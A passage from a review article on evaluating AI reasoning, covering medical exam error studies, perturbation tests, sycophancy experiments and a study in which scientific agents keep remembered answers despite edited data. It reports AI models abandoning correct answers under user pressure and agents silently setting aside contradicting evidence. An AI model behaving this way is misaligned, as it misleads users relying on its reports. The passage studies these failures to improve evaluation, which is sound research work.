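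Fourteen of the MedQA questions had lost a figure needed to answer them, and another 12 had ambiguous wording that the question banks had since corrected. One of these 12 describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks for the cause. The bank now mentions that the baby has muscle spasms during a blood pressure reading, which points to a deletion on chromosome 22. MedQA's version lacks this clue, so the mother's drinking during pregnancy is also a reasonable answer. Because of this flaw in the question, a model that argued well for that answer would appear to have given a plausible but wrong one.

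That leaves 37 real errors. Removing the 26 faulty questions changes the error rate as follows:

original rate = 63 ÷ 1,273 = 4.9%

corrected rate = 37 ÷ (1,273 − 26) = 37 ÷ 1,247 = 3.0%

The corrected error rate is still approximate because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 missed. Some of the 1,210 questions it got right probably have the same faults, and o1 may have chosen the expected answer by luck or because it had seen the question in training. This makes little difference to the error rate, which would rise only to 3.1% if 50 such questions were removed.

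It is less clear how often the model reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. Liu and colleagues call these cases "silent failures" and did not look for them. If 5% of the 1,210 right answers had a flawed rationale, there would be about 60 such cases, compared with 37 confirmed errors. Jin and colleagues found a rate of about 35% for GPT-4V, although that was an older model answering questions about pictures.

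The models also usually failed to point out when a question was faulty. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini mentioned a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, did so in six. This matters outside exams because a doctor who forgets to attach a scan needs to be told.

Two of the researchers read o1's reasoning on the 37 remaining questions and sorted the errors into four classes.

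| Class of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining information | 11 | Emphasised a 76-year-old man's asbestos exposure over his weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking, which pointed to lung cancer |
| Choosing treatment | 11 | Chose griseofulvin for a fungal skin infection when guidelines recommend itraconazole |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | Went straight to heparin after a transient ischaemic attack with a normal CT scan, without first imaging the blood vessels |
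| Basic principles | 6 | Confused two kinds of statistical bias, lead-time bias and measurement bias |

The asbestos case would count as anchoring in Kenaston and colleagues' error tree. As in the asthma case, the fact was real, but the model gave it the wrong weight.

Reading the reasoning can also separate errors that look identical in an answer key. One question involved a patient with a shortage of the antibody IgA. This condition often goes with coeliac disease, which leaves patients short of vitamins including vitamin E, and a lack of vitamin E can cause anaemia and unsteady movement. All four models that Liu and colleagues tested got it wrong, and at least three did so in different ways:

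- o1 suspected the IgA shortage and knew the effects of vitamin E deficiency, but did not connect the two.
- GPT-4.5 took the anaemia and unsteadiness for signs of an inherited disorder and ruled out the right option.
- o3-mini chose the only option that mentioned antibodies.

The first two rationales contain real medical knowledge, and a reader who didn't know the missing link would find them hard to fault. The third is close to a guess from the wording, and a careful reader could see that.

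### Newer models

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of a newer model. It tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from an official sample paper for the MRCP, an exam for British doctors training in internal medicine. The model answered each question three times in its fast mode and three times in its slower Thinking mode, scoring 94.8% and 97.2% respectively. GPT-4 had scored about 85% on MRCP questions in a 2024 study. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, compared the 46 wrong answers with the official explanations and classified the point where the reasoning first went wrong. The kappa for their agreement was 0.78.

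The most common error, in 12 of the 46, was misreading or contradicting the information in the question. In another 11, the model chose a familiar diagnosis over a more likely one. The reviewers classed none of the 46 mainly as an invented or false medical fact. In an earlier study of GPT-4 on the same paper, factual errors had been among the most common. A reader who looked only for false medical statements would therefore have missed most of GPT-5.2's errors. However, the sample is small, and the 46 errors came from only 12 questions in the fast mode and 11 in the slower one, with some questions counted in both.

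More reasoning sometimes made the answers worse. One question asked how a drug had disturbed the patient's blood salts. The fast mode gave the right answer, a well-known mechanism, in two of three attempts. Thinking mode got the question wrong in two of three attempts. The model considered the right mechanism but rejected it as "too trivial" and looked for something more elaborate.

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, researchers read a selection of GPT-5's explanations of medical evidence. The model sometimes inverted a conclusion by taking phrases such as "no significant" as a sign of a negative result when the numbers were positive. It also overstated weak evidence. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms, it acknowledged that no randomised trials existed but still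 answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". An attentive reader could catch the overstatement from the explanation alone, but would have to check the numbers to catch the inverted conclusion.

Larger reviews confirm that knowing the facts is often not enough, but they classify errors differently. In *From knowledge to judgment*, nursing educators reviewed 1,440 wrong answers that leading 2025 models had given on China's nurse licensing exam. They attributed 43% to clinical reasoning and 27% to wrong priorities. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study of Spanish exams, attributed 39% of 253 wrong answers to knowledge gaps, the largest group, and 27% to reasoning errors. But an LLM judge assigned those labels, no clinician checked them, and a second model agreed with the judge only moderately (kappa 0.43). The two studies' percentages are not comparable because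 they depend on where each study draws the line between not knowing a fact and not using it.

Clinicians have also judged models' reasoning favourably. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 outputs from a tool used in African primary care. Reviewers judged that alternative diagnoses were considered well in 83% of outputs and partially in 15%. Major gaps or misleading information appeared in 24 outputs (1.6%). In one of these, the tool did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. The tool's task was easier than diagnosing a patient from scratch, because it commented on a clinician's own assessment and correctly agreeing with that assessment counted as good reasoning. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a small pilot study on back pain, physiotherapy experts rated the reasoning of three 2025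 models as competent or proficient but found weaknesses in its logical coherence.

### The steps before the final diagnosis

Researchers can ask a model for its intermediate results instead of reading its rationale. In medicine, the most important of these is the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 published cases in stages. At each stage, the model answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis or the treatment. Medical students marked the responses against an answer key.

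*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, reports that all of the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The second figure makes the models look worse than they were because the scoring was all-or-nothing. The questions asked the model to select every option that applied, and a response failed if it missed one right option or included one wrong one. A list with five of six conditions right therefore failed just like a list with none. When scored by the share of each question answered correctly, the differential was still well behind the final diagnosis, by about 21 percentage points.

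Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The results are consistent with this, but a model that listed too many conditions would also have failed. Grading the rationales might have shown whether they were right, but the students did not do this. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning settings where they could and did not give doctors the same questions. *VeriDx* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read images as well as text. These models did well when they received all the information at once and worse when they had to work through a case in stages, and many gave acceptable final answers after poor intermediate reasoning.

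Doctors also have to decide which information to collect. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on this with 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and in each round the model had to request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. In the final round, the models requested only about 26% of the available information on average, and often left genetic results unread.

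On a rubric for clinical reasoning, 91% of their rationales still reached the threshold for high quality, and the graders identified a reasoning error in only 9%. Yet fewer than half of the diagnoses were fully correct in either the first or the last round. Most of the others were partly correct, for example naming the right type of leukaemia but not the subtype that guides treatment. A rationale can be sound given the results the model has seen, yet give no hint that the model never requested an important test. A reader has to know what other tests were available to notice the omission.

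The grader in this study was a language model, which the researchers had validated against one haematologist. Language-model graders often miss errors, so the true rate may be higher than 9%. Braitsch and colleagues write in their abstract that the reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but their results show a moderate positive correlation of 0.56 across 17 models, meaning that models with better rationales tended to be more accurate.

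### Clear explanations with less evidence

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, tested whether explanations become vaguer as the evidence gets weaker, which would at least give readers a warning. They used five versions of each of 40 rare cases: the complete report, one without the name of the disease, and three that left out more and more of the important clues. Two small, older models diagnosed every version: GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which specialises in medicine. Two physicians and two senior medical interns gave the responses 5,600 scores for seven qualities, including the accuracy of the diagnosis and the clarity of the explanation.

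GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95% on the complete reports to 32.5% on the versions with the fewest clues. This drop exaggerates the weakness of its reasoning, because the complete reports named the disease and an expert might also fail without the best clues. Its explanations stayed clear, however. On the versions with the fewest clues, they still scored 0.88 out of 1 for communication, while the score for diagnostic accuracy was only 0.45. HuatuoGPT was less accurate overall, but its errors were easier to see because its explanations became visibly weaker when its diagnosis was wrong.

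In one case the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. Both models gave confident arguments for duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along, although HuatuoGPT's reasoning included signs of the correct condition. Human reviewers scored HuatuoGPT's diagnosis zero, while automated judges that had been given the correct diagnosis awarded it full marks.

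In 69% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong diagnoses, the right disease appeared in the reasoning. Ajmal M. and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often has the knowledge but does not commit to it. However, the prompt required the models to list three to five possible diagnoses, and a program counted any mention of the right one, even if the model named it only to rule it out. Still, the finding suggests that a clinician would often get more from the list of possibilities than from the final answer.

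### What expert readers can miss

Expert reading is slow, so the samples are small and the models are often out of date by publication. Preparing and scoring the cases in *CLExEval* took about 1,000 hours, or two and a half hours for each of the 400 responses. Liu and colleagues based their four classes on 37 errors, enough to show that each kind occurs but too few to show which is most common in general.

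Most of the readers also had the benefit of hindsight. The physicians in the GPT-4V study and the reviewers of GPT-5.2's errors had the official answers and explanations, and Liu and colleagues knew that every answer they were reading was wrong. A bad step is much easier to find when you know there is one, and a doctor who asks a model about a patient has no official answer to check against. These studies therefore show that experts can find the errors when they look for them, but not how many they would notice in ordinary work.

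Some leading models no longer show their full reasoning. Ajmal M. and colleagues had planned to include GPT-5.1 but dropped it because it replied, "I cannot provide step-by-step internal diagnostic reasoning", and offered a short explanation instead. Braitsch and colleagues left the GPT-5 and Gemini models out of their reasoning analysis because they provided only summaries. For such models, reviewers can judge only the explanation written for the user, which may leave out the step where the error began.

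Even a complete rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the first wrong statement in it did not necessarily cause the wrong answer. When GPT-5.2 dismissed the right mechanism as "too trivial", that remark may have led to the error, or the model might have given another answer anyway.

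## Tests that alter the question or the evidence

Researchers can check what a conclusion depends on by making one change to the question or the evidence and running the model again. They must know in advance what effect the change should have. Adding an irrelevant paragraph to an economics problem, for example, should not affect the answer, while swapping two columns of data should reverse a conclusion about which is larger. If the result differs from what they expected, something other than the question and the evidence helped produce the conclusion.

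Each question is compared with an altered version of itself, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. The method compares only the model's conclusions, so it works whether or not the rationale is faithful. Its weakness is that it relies on an assumption about how each change should affect the answer. A change that looks harmless can make a question harder, and some of the lost accuracy is then due to the added difficulty.

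### Removing the expected answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions described earlier, and replaced the right option ("Reassurance" in one question) with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct on 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68, reasoning step by step.

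| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Partial knowledge is often enough to find the best option in the original question, but in the altered one a model must be sure enough to reject every remaining option, including a reasonable second choice. A doctor with partial knowledge would also lose marks on the altered version, though the researchers did not give doctors the questions. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a model that truly reasoned through a case would do equally well on both versions, and that the losses thus suggest the models were matching familiar patterns.

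DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but their scores on the altered versions differed by 25 points. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, although with so few questions even DeepSeek-R1's loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 Japanese licensing questions. But those questions were unaltered, so the scores do not show whether later models have overcome the weakness.

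### Adding irrelevant information

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) makes the opposite kind of change, adding material that should have no effect. It uses 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem contains a red herring, a passage of typically about 37 words that looks relevant but is not needed. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, which gave 45,402 scored responses.

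Akimitsu estimated the effect of the red herring with a regression:

y = β₁d + β₂e + (model effect) + (problem effect) + error

Here y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, d is 1 if the problem contains the red herring, and e is 1 if the prompt requests an explanation. The model and problem effects account for some models being better and some problems harder. The estimate of β₁ was −0.123, so the red herring lowered the chance of a right answer by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the largest drop was 27 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the red herring's effect.

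For the responses to prompts that requested an explanation, a language model also graded the reasoning against the worked solution:

| Share of responses | Without the red herring | With the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the stated reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

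The red herring made the answers and the reasoning worse, but the answers still followed from the reasoning about as often as before. With the red herring, 84.6% of answers followed from the stated reasoning and only 49.1% were right, so at least 35.5% of responses gave a wrong answer that followed from their reasoning. Without it, the minimum was 23.7%. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the argument would have accepted all of these wrong answers, though an economist who checked the argument itself might have caught many of them.

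Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. But the reasoning models started higher (66.5% against 44.3%), so they lost about 17% of their right answers, while the others lost about 31%. With only five models in the non-reasoning group, the experiment can't rule out some protection.

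The paper also reports that accuracy fell most on problems that the models had rated as easy, dropping by 17.6 points on the easiest-rated quarter and by 6.1 on the hardest. However, models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems without the red herring, so their accuracy on these could not fall. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model rarely solved, the trend weakened and was no longer significant.

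The study did not compare the models with people. Students expect every sentence of an exam problem to matter, so many would probably lose marks too. Akimitsu also keeps the problems private so that models can't train on them, so most readers cannot check whether each added passage is truly irrelevant. Still, a patient's file or a company's accounts contain far more than 37 words of irrelevant material, so the same test would be worth running in medicine, law and finance.

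### Errors that people also make

A model's error is harder for a reader to catch if the reader would have made it too. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, measured how often models' logical errors match common human ones. They give this example of a problem that people find difficult:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
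- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of people say yes. The right answer is no, because Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is true. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. Because a king appears in the first alternative, they take Sally's king as settling the question and drop the second alternative too early.

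Richardson and colleagues used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in unfamiliar contexts, such as an alchemist studying imaginary substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. They then calculated

fallacy share = (wrong answers that match the predicted human fallacy) ÷ (all logically wrong answers)

The share of errors that people also make was higher for models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.36. Correctness averaged 40.6% and had no such relationship with the ranking, so better-ranked models made about as many errors as the others. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) had reported a similar trend on an earlier set of problems, where human-like fallacies rose from 18% of GPT-3's judgements to 34% of GPT-4's.

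The researchers then reversed the order of the statements. This doesn't change what logically follows from them, but it often prevents people from committing the fallacy, and it had the same effect on the models. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became right answers, as did 68% of GPT-4.5's, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. A professional might therefore get a different conclusion from the same facts by listing them in another order.

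We can't infer much from these results about how often models make logical errors in general, because Richardson and colleagues chose the problems to provoke such errors. The reasoning models also had a limited thinking budget, and all the models are now old. A newer study, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), gave 142 people and 46 models everyday questions about cause and effect. People averaged 71%, the most accurate open-weight model did about as well, and the questions that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too. Readers probably overlook errors that they would make themselves, but neither study tested this.

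### Asking the same question ten times

Repeating a question word for word should not change the answer. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each hypothesis was true or false and compared its answers with the published results. The 2024 version, GPT-3.5, was right 76.5% of the time, and the 2025 version, GPT-5 mini, was right 80% of the time.

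GPT-5 mini's overall score of 80% is at most about four percentage points higher than it would have got by answering "true" every time. It nearly always did answer "true", so when the published study had not supported the hypothesis, it was right only 16.4% of the time. Even if it was right about every supported hypothesis, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have had support for its overall score to reach 80%, and answering "true" every time would have been right about all of those.

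Cicek and colleagues corrected for chance by assuming that a guesser would score 50%, which reduced the 80% to 60%. The D in Washington State University's announcement of the study, *AI gets a D*, comes from that 60%. The usual formula for kappa instead uses the actual shares of true and false answers, which gives at most about 0.23.

GPT-5 mini was right in all ten attempts on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong in all ten on 13.9%. Its answers varied on the remaining 13.2%. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. That would reveal the hypotheses on which its answers vary, but not the slightly larger group on which it is always wrong.

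The answer key is imperfect, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, because a hypothesis that fails in one study may still be true. The model also saw none of the data, so the experiment tested its predictions of what the research would find. Researchers had considered every hypothesis in the sample plausible enough to test and defend in print, and the model rarely identified the ones that had failed.

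### When a user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to abandon a right answer when a user objects without real evidence. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured it with 500 questions from a collection of consumer medical information. For each question they prepared a plausible false claim, which a physician checked. The user made the claim either in the first message or after the model had answered correctly. The researchers also varied the user's stated profession, whether the user cited invented sources, and whether the model's instructions contained the right answer. They tested five open-weight models in a total of 1.2 million trials.

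The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim came first and 7.0% of the time when it came after a right answer. In the second case, the rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models gave in more often to users who said they were physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%). Putting the right answer in the models' instructions reduced the rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

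Citing several invented sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% when the claim came first, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the claim came after a right answer. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered can concentrate on checking the objection. In the two models whose reasoning they analysed, 24% of the reasoning text was about the user's claim and evidence when the claim came after a right answer, against 18% when it came first. This is only a correlation, and the reasoning text may not reflect what produced the answer.

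These rates are far lower than those in the exam experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, where the models usually followed a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The users in Ping and colleagues' study instead made a medical claim in conversation. The two studies also tested different models, so the rate from one study is a poor guide to another setting. GPT-OSS-120B graded every response, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with human grades in a check (kappa 0.87).

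### Changing the data behind a question

In the experiments so far, the researchers repeated a question, changed its wording or changed the conversation around it. Scientific agents also receive data files, which they analyse by writing and running code. Benchmarks usually check their final answers against a key taken from a published study. A right answer doesn't prove that an agent can analyse data, because it may already have known the answer or ruled out the other options.

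In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this on 18 multiple-choice questions by editing the data. The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published single-cell studies. Single-cell data record each gene's activity in each of thousands of cells. One question asks which gene the researchers used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 (the right answer) and PAX7.

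Zhang and Li first chose a simple statistic that would settle each question. For the question of which gene best marks endothelial cells, they used a gene's average activity in those cells minus its average activity in all other cells, so the gene with the highest value is the best marker. They then made three edited versions of each data file.

| Version | Edit in the tendon question | Correct response |
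|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Intact | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename the samples | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | Change the answer or report that the data can't settle the question |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also passed all the files, including the originals, through the same program to remove traces of editing, because an agent had detected a swap during development from a file name left in the file's header.

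The agents were Claude Code with three Claude models, OpenAI's Codex with two GPT-5.6 models, and the biomedical agent Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5. Each run started from scratch without web access. The agents had to give an answer, a confidence level and a judgement of how well the data supported the answer. They answered each version of each question three times, except Biomni, which answered each version once.

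### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li compare the runs in sets, each containing one run on the original, one on the withdrawn and one on the reversed data. A set passes only if all of the following are true:

- On the original data, the answer is right.
- On the withdrawn data, the agent changes its answer or reports that the data do not support one.
- On the reversed data, the agent gives the answer that the edited data support.

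Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of sets that pass:

evidence-grounded accuracy = (sets that meet all three conditions) ÷ (all sets)

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the tendon question correctly in all three of its runs on the original data. When PECAM1 was missing from the file, it wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". It also chose PECAM1 on the reversed data. It therefore scored 3/3 for accuracy on this question and 0/3 for evidence-grounded accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reported the missing evidence and switched to PAX7 on the reversed data every time, so it scored 3/3 on both measures.

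Opus was run three times on each of the 18 questions, which gave 54 sets. It was right on the original data in 98% of runs, followed the reversed data in 59%, and reported that the withdrawn data did not support an answer in 41%. It met all three conditions in only 19 of the 54 sets, so its evidence-grounded accuracy was 35%.

| Agent | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
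|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude Code agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Shuffling and renaming changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so random variation does not explain the gap.

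These agents still earned 77% of the available marks when the evidence was withdrawn. They reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Failures on the reversed data are harder to excuse, because those data do support an answer. The agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

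Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. When data was withdrawn, Haiku often changed its answer without reporting that anything was missing. Those changes could have been guesses, so the result does not show that weaker models use evidence better. When Zhang and Li required an explicit report of the missing data, all the agents scored between 17% and 28%.

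An agent can also score low without misinforming the user. PECAM1 is a standard marker for endothelial cells, and the question asks which gene the researchers used, so an agent that answers from memory is still correct. Evidence-grounded accuracy measures whether the answer would have changed if the data had been different. This matters most in new research, where nobody has an answer key and researchers analyse the data because the results might contradict what people expect.

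### Competition between prior knowledge and data

The agents might have ignored the reversed data because they couldn't analyse them, or because what they already knew outweighed the result. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in the data, the question and the options. This kept the evidence the same but stopped the agents from using what they knew about each gene.

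| Claude Code agents, ten questions | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Right without data | 87% | 27% |
| Right with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the names replaced, the agents were almost as accurate on the original data as before, so they could still do the analysis. Without the data, they did little better than guessing. They followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and the GPT agents changed in a similar way. This is good evidence that prior knowledge had been competing with the data, although replacing the names also removed other clues to what the questions meant.

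Replacing the names with codes helped less when the evidence was missing. The agents still earned 52% of the marks on the withdrawn data, down from 79%. They often checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the fourth because it was the only one not in the file. Elimination is a reasonable way to answer a multiple-choice question, but real investigations seldom come with a short list that is sure to contain the answer.

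Zhang and Li also tried four problems with artificial genetic data, which the agents could have known little about beforehand. The agents' answers changed to match the reversed data about as often (53%) as repeated runs on the same data agreed (47%). But their estimates were often inaccurate. On one problem, the true value was 2.40 before the reversal and −2.40 after it, and Opus answered 1.87 and then −1.87. Its answer changed sign with the data, as it should have, but it scored zero both times because both answers were too far from the true value.

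### Graders that reward ignoring the evidence

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test the graders. They calculated how often a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. A grader that rewards following the evidence should get close to 1, and one whose scores are unrelated to this should get 0.5. The benchmark's own scoring got 0.11, and two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got 0.12 and 0.10.

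The benchmark produced this result because its key still contained the original answer, so it marked an agent wrong for following the edited data. The judges could also see a shortened record of the agent's analysis, but they had the same key and no information about the edits. For one question about tooth decay, the researchers deleted every cell from deeply decayed teeth. Claude Code, Codex and Biomni all detected that these samples were missing but still gave the expected answer, a gene called VCAM1. The benchmark gave all three full marks, and the Opus judge gave each 7 out of 10.

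A benchmark's answer key can disagree with its data even when nobody has edited the data. A simple statistic could settle 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions, but Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the official answer. In one of the four, the gene in the official answer was a weaker marker than another option, so an agent that analysed the data correctly would have lost marks.

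Three repairs each solved part of the problem:

- **An option to say that the data are insufficient.** This reduced the marks that the Claude Code agents earned on withdrawn data from 77% to 31%. They never chose it on the original data. It helped little with reversed data, where marks for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%.
- **Different instructions for the judge.** Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. The scores of 0.12 and 0.10 rose to 0.83 and 0.73. In the tooth decay example, the Opus judge now gave 3 out of 10 instead of 7.
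- **Comparing the agent's answers with each other.** On the artificial problems, a grader can check whether the second answer is the correct reversal of the first, even if both are inaccurate. This would give Opus credit for 1.87 and −1.87.

The first two are easy to apply to ordinary work. A user can tell an agent that "the data do not settle this" is an acceptable answer, and a reviewer can check whether the analysis supports the conclusion before asking whether the conclusion sounds right. Neither will catch every case. Even when given the option to decline, the agents did so in only 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence.

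### Should an agent trust surprising data?

Zhang and Li swapped values in the data so that, for example, a well-known muscle gene appeared to be active in the lining of blood vessels. A scientist who saw this would suspect a labelling error before doubting the textbooks, and would be right. Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same conclusion on a question about RHO, a gene that is normally active in the eye's rod cells. The edited data showed it in cone cells instead. Sonnet wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". The run counted as a failure, although Sonnet had correctly worked out that something was wrong with the data and told the user.

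The first of Zhang and Li's two replies is that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with the data. This is persuasive, because a scientist who overrules a measurement should say so. The agents did give some warning on the form where they rated the support for their answers. They claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal. But a user would have had to see the rating to get that warning, and even then would not have known why it was low.

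Their second reply is that agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types (67%, compared with 61% overall). This is weaker evidence because it rests on only seven questions. Two of them allow a second reasonable analysis, and no run followed the reversal on one of those two.

The experiment with coded gene names cannot settle the matter. Without the names, the agents had no reason to suspect the reversed data, so a sensible sceptic would also have followed the data more often. The experiment does show that the agents could read the reversed result. Users most need to know when an agent has set the data aside. If it answered "PECAM1, although your data point to PAX7" rather than just "PECAM1", a researcher would know to look for a labelling error or a discovery.

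### How much 18 questions can show

The sample is small, and effectively smaller than the number of runs, because an agent tends to do the same thing each time it sees the same question. Zhang and Li allowed for this in their margins of error. For Opus, the share of runs that followed the reversed data could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%. The ranking of the agents and the exact figure of 41% are therefore unreliable.

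There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that high accuracy on these questions did not show that the agents had relied on the data. All five models, from two companies, earned most of the marks on data without the evidence, and each failed to follow the reversed data in more than a quarter of runs.

It is harder to say how often this would happen in other research. Zhang and Li could use only questions that a single statistic would settle, and many of these are about well-known genes and cell types, where a model's prior knowledge is strongest. With less familiar material, an agent would have less prior knowledge to rely on and might follow the data more closely, as agents did when the names were hidden. But agents that run their own experiments can also form expectations during an investigation, and they sometimes ignore later results that contradict them.

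## Following an AI investigation step by step

An agent that chooses its own experiments can fail in ways that don't show in its final answer. It may never run the test that matters, or it may run it and keep its old hypothesis despite a clear result. Researchers can tell these failures apart by reading the agent's trace. Two studies from 2026 did this in detail. One labelled the steps that agents took on tasks in chemistry, physics and materials science. The other had agents investigate invented systems for which the researchers could calculate the result of every possible experiment.

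### Labelling the steps

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In four of these, the agent carried out a known kind of procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it had to work out the structure of a compound, the ions in a solution or the wiring of a resistor network. In the eighth, it planned how to synthesise a molecule. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds (the software that prompts a model and runs its tools).

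The agents came close to full marks on some of the procedures, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest compound and ion tasks. To see how they reasoned, the researchers analysed a sample of the traces. The paper puts the sample at 626 traces, and Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts it at 619. The analysis had three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the steps. A hypothesis is a claim that the agent could revise, a test is any action that seeks information, and evidence is whatever a tool returns. A justification interprets the evidence. A commitment is a conclusion that the agent holds to without full support.
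2. The same model then linked the steps, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or from a result to the interpretation that drew on it. It recorded an update as a link from an old hypothesis to its revised version.
3. A program searched the links for patterns. A hypothesis with no link to a test is an untested claim, and a result that the agent never used is ignored evidence.

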